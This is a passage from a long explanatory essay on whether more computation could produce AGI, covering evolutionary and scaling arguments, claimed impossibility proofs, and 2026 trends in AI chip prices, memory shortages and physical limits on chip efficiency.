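Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second premise can mean two things. It might mean that a problem solved by a blind process cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it too, by whatever method. This reading depends on confidence in engineers and has little to do with the price of computers. Or it might mean that a computer could repeat the process with a genetic algorithm, a program that makes many variants of a design, keeps the best and varies those again. The argument then depends on how much computation that would take.

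They estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and they imagine squeezing a billion years of evolution into a one-year run:

FLOP/s = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹

Simulating a neuron takes from about 1 FLOP/s, in models that treat many neurons together, to about 10¹⁰ in very detailed ones. Shulman and Bostrom give a total of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although multiplying the inputs they list gives a low end of about 10³⁴. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer did 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude, barely enough to reach 10³¹.

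Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection is driven by contests between parasites and immune systems, lethal mutations keep recurring, and selection often works against intelligence because large brains use so much energy. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to choose among these figures.

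If some program is an AGI, a computer with no limit on computation could find it by generating every program of the same length and testing each one. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, the length of about 125 characters of text, and no physical computer could try them all. Somebody would also have to write a test that recognises an AGI. So some amount of computation would probably be enough to find AGI with almost no understanding of how it works, but that amount is far too large to matter in practice.

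### Did evolution get lucky?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. The fact that people exist does not show this, because of an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

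Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in 100 is after tails, so she should put the chance of heads at 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her own existence is also evidence that many people exist, which favours tails by 100 to 1 before she learns her room number. The two effects cancel, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

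The Self-Indication Assumption supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe should contain vastly more observers like us, so our existence strongly favours that possibility. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many such observers must become certain of it, which may be a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we can't infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve just from the fact that humans did, so Shulman and Bostrom have to look for other evidence.

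It probably does not take extraordinary luck for a simple nervous system to evolve into that of a clever animal. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use on their own. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches of the family tree. Intelligent observers would find intelligence among their own ancestors however unlikely it was to evolve, but they would not necessarily find it in octopuses. Luck could still have played a part earlier, when the first neurons evolved, or later, since only one surviving lineage reached human-level intelligence.

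The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter called a step "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom borrow the economist Robin Hanson's comparison with someone who has one hour to pick a series of locks. Among the rare people who succeed, every hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left at the end is about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so a lot of time left over suggests there were few hard locks.

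Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. With seven hard steps, only about (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over a fifth, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth. The model makes dozens of hard steps very unlikely, but it barely constrains how hard each step was, and one sufficiently improbable step would make intelligence extremely rare.

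There may have been no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions Carter's assumptions in light of newer research on Earth's history. Its lead author, the geomicrobiologist Dan Mills, said that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*. If he is right, the evolutionary argument is stronger than Shulman and Bostrom could show. Engineers would still have to find a route that needs much less computation than evolution did.

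### Learning at scale

Today's most capable systems came from a different approach, in which a program learns from examples and practice. The argument for it runs:

1. General learning methods improve steadily as they get more computation.
2. Nothing stops this improvement before it covers the full range of human intellectual work.
3. So enough computation will produce AGI.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, made the case for the first premise in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers who tried to build human knowledge into their programs repeatedly lost to those who used general methods, such as search and learning, with much more computation. This is a strong record, but in all these fields a program can easily find out whether it did well, as a chess program does when it wins or loses.

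A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the improvement in language models. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve, now called a scaling law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and a million times as much halves it. This trend cannot continue forever, because no amount of computation makes human writing perfectly predictable.

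The formula holds only when the amount of data grows along with the computation. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Computation depends on model size multiplied by the amount of text, so a million times more computation requires about 1,000 times more text. Developers already use much of the good text on the internet, so for further progress they need new sources, such as text written by models, or methods that learn more from each example.

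Developers also need the right training task. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. Training a model to predict the next word rewards knowledge and reasoning only as far as they improve its predictions. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. But nobody has an automatic check for whether a ten-year research programme was worth starting, and waiting for the results of each programme would make training very slow.

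Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, argues that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, replies that large neural networks can in principle represent almost any such model. He thinks the real question is whether a system can learn such a model from a feasible amount of text, and he finds that many other objections to language models reduce to this question. If so, the second premise depends on data at least as much as on computation.

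Learning at scale has better evidence behind it than brain emulation or artificial evolution, because developers have used it to build increasingly capable systems, including the ones that some people already call AGI. But their progress also depended on data and new ideas, so we can't conclude from it that computation alone would have been enough.

### What a graph of computing power leaves out

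Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks computation figures are of very little use for predicting when AGI will come. He argues that the date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computation, and he says even a good graph won't make their forecast reliable if they don't know the other two.

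Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and therefore expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky himself once relied on hardware trends to predict runaway growth in machine intelligence by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer stands by that argument.

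Yudkowsky still expects AGI eventually, because brains show that the problem can be solved and people keep making progress on it. He thinks a skilled designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another, so some tasks take much less computation on a chip. His objection therefore applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive and to the idea that only computation is missing.

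Scaling laws let developers predict how much a given method will gain from more computation, which Moravec could not do. But nobody knows how low a language model's loss (its prediction error) would have to be for it to be an AGI, or whether any loss would be low enough, so forecasters still have to guess how much computation AGI takes.

### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Some researchers think that no realistic amount of computation would be enough. In the most formal argument for this view, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it. The Dutch technology publication Computable reported this as showing that there will never be enough computing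 power to create AGI by machine learning.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and every possible learning method. Her data consist of situations paired with what people did in them. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves suitably more often than random guessing would:

chance of a suitable behaviour ≥ (suitable behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + a small margin

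The bar is very low, which makes the result sound more striking. The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. In that problem, a solver sees strings of symbols, each with a yes or no answer, and must work out whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, she could solve this problem by running the method on the strings and checking whether it beat chance. So no such method can exist unless the problem is easy after all.

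Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in that last step. The strings and answers in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern, but human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. So the proof shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists had long accepted. It leaves open whether an efficient method can learn human behaviour.

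He adds that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, although a neural network did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy doubts that human behaviour includes the hard patterns, because people can hold only a little in memory at once. Defenders might reply that people can follow any algorithm, but people use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning might become much easier if the data included the written steps. He accepts that nobody has proved that AGI is learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the claimed proof. It is convincing, and the claimed proof gives no good reason to think that AGI is out of reach.

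In his later paper, Guerzhoy argues more broadly against claims of this kind. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If no physical process can do that efficiently, then either it happened here by an almost impossibly lucky accident, or problems that computer scientists consider intractable have efficient solutions after all. This argument works against the claim that producing intelligence is intractable by any means. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, whose proof concerns learning from examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution produced people.

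### If minds are not computation

A few philosophers and scientists reject the idea that computation can produce a mind. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human thought goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use some special quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use it too. This reply defends the possibility of AGI, but if Penrose is right, faster conventional chips will not be enough to achieve it. Chalmers, like most people who work on the subject, thinks Penrose is wrong.

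John Searle and Ned Block raised a different worry, that a machine could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. This would not rule out AGI, which requires only that the machine can do the work. A more serious problem would arise if a non-physical mind influenced the brain and no machine could copy that mind. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind but does not consider the matter settled.

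### What forecasters think of "ever"

In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half. Forecasters now tend to give higher odds. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80 percent. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

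A median of 80 percent means that at least half the panel saw at least a 20 percent chance that AGI would not arrive, or would not be generally agreed to have arrived, this century. Someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually could still answer 80 percent, because it might come after 2100 or the panelists might never agree on what counts. The question also covers every possible obstacle. One panelist might leave 20 percent for the chance that computation stops getting cheaper too soon, while another who thinks chips hardly matter might leave 20 percent for a war or a worldwide ban.

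## Is computation still getting cheaper?

Through 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought more computation each year, even though transistors had almost stopped getting cheaper. In 2026 chips and memory ran short, and people who rented chips generally got less computation per dollar than a year earlier.

### Transistors are shrinking more slowly

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 7 nanometres (nm), which once referred to a part of the transistor but is now only a label. The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better measure of progress. Apple's phone chips are useful for tracking it because Apple is usually among the first customers for each new process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Apple announces the transistor counts, and outside analysts measure the chips' area.

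| Process | Apple chip | Year | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | A10 | 2016 | 26 |
| 10 nm | A11 | 2017 | 49 |
| 7 nm | A12 | 2018 | 83 |
| 5 nm | A14 | 2020 | 134 |
| 3 nm | A17 Pro | 2023 | 183 |

Transistor density rose fivefold in the four years to 2020, but only 37 percent in the next three years. That slowdown lengthened the doubling time from less than two years to more than six. TSMC, which began mass production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, advertises a density gain of at least 15 percent over 3 nm for a chip with a typical mix of circuits.

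On-chip memory explains part of the slowdown. A processor keeps the data it is working on in small memory cells, usually made of six transistors each, which take up a large share of many chips. TSMC's smallest cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm to 0.021 at 5 nm, but it was still 0.021 in the main version of the 3 nm process. The 2 nm process fits only about a tenth more memory into the same area. For logic circuits, which do the calculating, TSMC advertised a 60 percent gain in density between 5 nm and 3 nm. But if half of a chip's area is memory that doesn't shrink, the whole chip shrinks by only about 19 percent.

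DRAM, the main working memory that sits on separate chips, became hard to shrink earlier. Each DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge and needs roughly the same amount of charge however narrow it is. Manufacturers have compensated by making the cells taller, and a cell is now dozens of times as tall as it is wide. The price per bit fell exponentially until about 2010 but has fallen much more slowly since.

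### Factories, wafers and the cost of a transistor

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This doesn't necessarily make transistors more expensive. Suppose each new factory produces the same number of wafers as the last. If transistor density doubles every two years, it quadruples in the time the factory's cost doubles, so the factory cost per transistor halves. But if density takes six years to double, the factory's cost rises 2.8-fold in that time, and the factory cost per transistor rises about 40 percent.

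The cost of a leading chip factory seems to have doubled every six to eight years in recent decades, rather than every four. It rose from one or two billion dollars in the mid-1990s to about $20 billion in 2021. Even so, few companies can keep up with the cost. About two dozen made the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do.

Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 30 centimetres across. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but journalists have reported about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm one. If the 2 nm wafer costs 50 percent more and holds 15 percent more transistors, each transistor costs about 30 percent more (1.5 ÷ 1.15). This is a rough figure for a new process, since large customers get discounts and factories waste fewer chips as they gain experience.

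People disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, show the cost reaching its lowest point in 2011, at 28 nm, then rising to about its 2005 level by 3 nm. But in 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated that the cost of having a large chip made, with the same number of transistors, roughly halved from $453 at 28 nm to $233 at 7 nm, then rose slightly to $238 at 5 nm. Both sets of figures are estimates, because chipmakers keep their contracts secret. Neither shows a fall after 7 nm, so cheaper transistors have probably contributed little to AI since about 2020.

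### Earlier announcements of the end

Engineers have expected the end of Moore's Law many times. In the early 1980s many thought light could not print features much smaller than a micrometre, or 1,000 nm. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems it would soon face. One was that an insulating layer inside each transistor was becoming so thin that current would leak through it.

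Engineers solved these problems. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which worked just as well in a thicker layer. A few years later Intel reduced leakage by raising part of the transistor into a fin, so the gate could control it from three sides. In 2019 chipmakers began selling chips printed with extreme ultraviolet light, many years later than planned. People have often predicted the end of Moore's Law.

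Optimists take this record as a reason to distrust new warnings. Between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and Apple's A14 in 2020, transistor density rose about 700,000-fold, doubling every two and a half years, and the supposed barriers interrupted it surprisingly little. Optimists accept that Moore's Law will end, but they want better reasons for a new warning than the old ones had.

Critics reply that density is the wrong trend to watch because power limits AI chips. If a chip holds twice as many transistors and each uses as much energy as before, the chip uses twice the power, and part of the chip may have to stay switched off. Optimists answer that designers run the fastest chips well beyond their most efficient speed. Halving the power slows such a chip by much less than half, so a designer could run more transistors a little more slowly. This gain runs out once the chip is working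 at its most efficient speed.

Critics also point out that new manufacturing methods take about 15 years to get from the laboratory to the factory. Steady improvement in the chips on sale therefore reflects old research, and could continue for years after researchers run out of new ideas. Dennard scaling, which let chips run faster without getting hotter, held for about three decades and then failed within a few years.

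Recent figures support the critics. They show a slowdown that has already happened, whereas earlier warnings were mostly forecasts. Transistor density rose 37 percent between Apple's A14 and A17 Pro chips, but it would have risen 2.3-fold if the long-run trend had continued.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

Epoch AI estimates the price-performance of AI chips sold in each quarter by dividing their combined performance by their total cost, covering 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025. To measure performance, it multiplies each chip's top speed, taken from its specifications, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. One 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations, so a chip gets less credit for speed gained by using shorter numbers. Most of these chips have no official price, so Epoch AI relies on reported deals and executives' statements, and adjusts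 for inflation. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so for those chips it estimates what the companies pay their manufacturing partners.

By this measure, price-performance grew about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. The estimated growth rate is faster than Cotra assumed in her forecast and hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that price-performance peaked in 2018.

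The growth was very uneven. Price-performance improved by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Since most of the gain came from this one change, it isn't strong evidence about what the next generation will bring. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the 49 percent figure in November 2026, but its data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises described below.

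The figures also depend on profit margins. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI counts Google's chip at what Google pays for it, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit. Stronger competition could therefore make computation cheaper even if transistors stopped improving.

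### Where the gains came from

The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does roughly 200 times as much on Epoch AI's measure. The two chips' published specifications allow a rough breakdown of that 200-fold gain:

- **Smaller transistors: about 5-fold.** Density rose from 25 million to about 130 million transistors per square millimetre.
- **More silicon: about 2.6-fold.** The GB300 joins two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest size that the printing machines can handle. The P100's processor was a single, smaller piece.
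- **Better use of each transistor: about 15-fold.** This is what remains after dividing 200 by the other two factors.

Much of the 15-fold gain came from specialised circuits. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying grids of numbers. The P100 did this with general-purpose circuits, which need a separate instruction for every few operations. In 2017 Nvidia added "tensor cores", which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and so use less energy handling instructions and moving data.

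Shorter numbers helped too. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so developers have moved much of their work from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones. The GB300 can also use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the length can make room for up to four times as many multipliers. Epoch AI's adjustment removes only a factor of two for each halving, so part of the 15-fold gain still comes from shorter numbers. Without any adjustment, the GB300 does about 700 times as many operations per second as the P100. Developers can't keep halving the length for long, since only two more halvings separate 4 bits from 1.

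Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that AI chips also became faster within a single number format. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic rose by 36 percent a year, and tensor cores and new number formats added to that. This is speed per chip, and chips have become more expensive, so speed per dollar has risen more slowly.

### Advertised speed and speed in use

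Users may get only a small part of an advertised gain in speed. Nvidia's V100, the first chip with tensor cores, could use them to do about 125 trillion operations per second, about 12 times as many as the P100 could do with the 32-bit numbers then standard for training. But in Nvidia's own test, the V100 trained an image-recognition network only 2.4 times as fast as the P100.

Faster arithmetic speeds up only part of a chip's work, because the chip also has to fetch data from memory. In 2023 Asterisk reported that fetching data took up 40 percent of training time for even the most efficient models. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic ten times as fast but has the same memory. If a job used to spend 60 percent of its time on arithmetic and 40 percent on memory, it now takes 0.6/10 + 0.4, or 0.46, of the original time. That makes it about 2.2 times as fast, and even infinitely fast arithmetic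 would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

Processors have long improved faster than the memory that supplies their data. According to Asterisk, processors' peak speed rose 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which DRAM delivers data rose only 30-fold. Programmers can partly make up for this by fetching data less often. One such method, FlashAttention, tripled the training speed of OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

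Advertised FLOP/s can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

### Rents in 2026

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour, and until late 2025 this was getting cheaper. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the price of one-year contracts for the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, fell from about $3 an hour in early 2023 to about $1.70 by October 2025. Most people in the market expected prices to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

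Instead, the price rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Demand from coding assistants and other AI agents had left no chips for short-term rental. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites sources in China who described a smaller rise of 20 to 30 percent.

Rents kept rising later in the year, though estimates of how much vary widely. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the Blackwell B200 and 160 percent for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Digital Citizen reported a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80. The estimates differ partly because buyers and sellers often make private deals through brokers, as Hindustan Times' *AI compute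 is the new oil—and needs a new market* explains. Advertised prices can also be well above what people pay. In mid-October the H100's median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, but one index of transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

A single company's price list avoids some of these problems. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports. The table converts them into computation per dollar, assuming 16-bit numbers and chips that run at full speed:

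| Chip | Hourly price before | Hourly price after | FLOP per dollar before | FLOP per dollar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ |

A customer who switched from H100s to B200s on the day of the price increase got about as much computation per dollar as the H100s had provided the day before. The A100s that Byrnes priced in early 2023 also provided about that much, at around 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Different companies set these prices, and customers who can use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers get much more from the new chips. But for 16-bit work at list prices, a renter's dollar bought about as much computation as it had more than three years earlier, despite better chips.

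Older and weaker chips became cheaper to rent. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median advertised rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, so part of the increase may reflect the arrival of more expensive models.

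### The memory shortage

AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, much of it in expensive stacks that deliver data quickly. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, but manufacturers shipped only about 4 percent more DRAM. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

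TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. That left fewer chips to rent and pushed rents up further.

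Because of the memory shortage, Nvidia is considering memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for its future Rubin Ultra chip, according to *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply would be enough for 50 percent more chips.

Prices were still rising at the end of the year, but more slowly. DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, according to IT之家. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts a rise of 10 to 15 percent in the fourth. The shortage was not easing, though. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two or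 three quarters.

The H100's rental price rose 35 percent, so a dollar bought about a quarter less computation than it had in January. The change for companies that buy their chips is less clear. At 2025 prices, newer chips do more computation per dollar, but the servers around them became more expensive, and Epoch AI's series doesn't yet cover 2026.

These prices rose because of scarcity, not because the chips became less efficient. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but demand grew faster. Memory and packaging were scarcer than advanced transistors. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of stacked memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Manufacturers can build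 more memory and packaging factories over several years, and prices will probably fall when they do. But new factories alone won't bring back the steady fall in memory prices that ended around 2010, because that fall came from shrinking the memory cells.

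## How much further can chips improve before physics stops them?

Physics limits how much a chip can do, even if new factories end the shortage. Today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching that limit, though the real figure could easily be five times higher or lower. Engineers already struggle with heat and the energy needed to move data, and transistors will probably stop shrinking in the 2030s. The Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is much further away.

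### Heat

A chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat, which has to leave through its surface. Nvidia's H100 uses up to 700 watts and has an area of 814 square millimetres. It gives off roughly ten times as much heat per square millimetre as the ring of an electric cooker.

The maximum power use of a single Nvidia processor rose from 400 to 2,300 watts in six years, according to *英伟达Rubin平台实现100%全液冷* (钟, 2026). Part of the increase is because newer processors contain more silicon, but fans can no longer remove enough heat. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) explains that Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, cools every component with liquid. Engineers are considering cooling channels a tenth of a millimetre wide for the next version, according to *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026).

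Data centres also have to change to supply newer chips with power. A cabinet of H100-generation processors used about 40 kilowatts, and a Blackwell cabinet about 120. A planned cabinet of 576 Rubin Ultra processors will use 600 kilowatts, as much as 500 American homes, according to *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. It will do 14 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Blackwell cabinet for five times the power, but few existing data centres could supply that much power to one cabinet.

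Some methods of packing transistors more tightly make cooling harder. Chipmakers are starting to move the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front. The Belgian research centre imec (2025) found that moving the wires could make a chip about 14 °C hotter, because heat spreads sideways less easily.

Better cooling can raise the limit on heat. But at any given power, a chip can do more operations per second only if each one takes less energy.

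### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, a trend called Koomey's law. (A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second.) After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years, which reduced the improvement per decade from 100-fold to 13-fold.

Nvidia has used most of its recent chip improvements to speed up calculations with short numbers. Its H100, from 2022, does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. A Rubin processor does 4 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, according to Wccftech, or about 1.7 × 10¹² per joule at 2,300 watts. That is less than 25 percent better after four years, while even the slower version of Koomey's law would have nearly tripled efficiency. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin does up to 2.2 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

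### Moving data costs more than computing

A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Sending a 16-bit number across the chip takes about 10 picojoules, and fetching one from DRAM takes about 80, enough energy for more than 500 operations.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023) that adding a bit uses as much energy as moving it 10 micrometres, a fraction of the width of a hair. A large chip is nearly 3,000 times as wide as that, so moving a bit across it uses far more energy than adding it.

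Smaller transistors take less energy to switch because their capacitance falls with their area. But thinner wires don't take less energy to charge (Shalf, 2025, *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*). Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a centimetre of wire had stayed at about 2 picofarads since 2007.

The cost is especially high when a language model writes, because the chip needs all of the model's internal numbers, or weights, for each new token (a word or piece of a word). *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates the energy for a small model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each:

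14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte × 20 picojoules per bit ≈ 2.24 joules per token

The arithmetic takes about 14 billion operations and 0.002 joules, so in this example fetching the weights takes about 1,000 times as much energy as computing with them.

Chips can get below the 2.24 joules that *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* treats as a floor even for better processors. The figure of 20 picojoules per bit is for the kind of memory found in phones. The stacked memory in AI chips takes 3.44 picojoules per bit, and *RPU* (2026) proposes a design that would take 1.45. A chip can also fetch each weight once and use it for many users at the same time, which is called batching. If 100 people share each fetch, each person's share of the energy falls to a hundredth. *More than MACs* (2025) notes that users may have to wait longer for their answers. Batching also doesn't remove the energy needed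 to fetch each user's own conversation.

### Shrinking the transistor

The forecast in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, concerns graphics processors, or GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. They used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that two things explained almost all of the progress: the size of the transistors and the number of cores, the small processing units on each chip. Their forecast works in four steps:

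1. Continue the past trends in transistor size and number of cores.
2. Stop the shrinking at a random limit, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is roughly the size of a silicon atom.
3. Let the number of cores keep growing until each core has about as few transistors as it can work with. The lowest number in the data was 600,000.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with different limits.

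In the median simulation run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The overall forecast is that progress ends between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs reaching 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Rubin GPU already reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the first GPUs have entered this range on schedule.

But the forecast has little bearing on AI, because it leaves out tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Rubin's tensor cores, using 4-bit numbers, are almost 400 times as fast as its 32-bit circuits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also ignore chips with several layers of transistors. And they measure transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process. That name tracked the smallest part of the transistor in their data, but it is a poor guide to how closely chipmakers can pack transistors.

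Imec's latest roadmap gives more useful measurements, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes. Designers assemble chips from standard blocks called cells. The distance between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a cell together show how much space the circuits take up:

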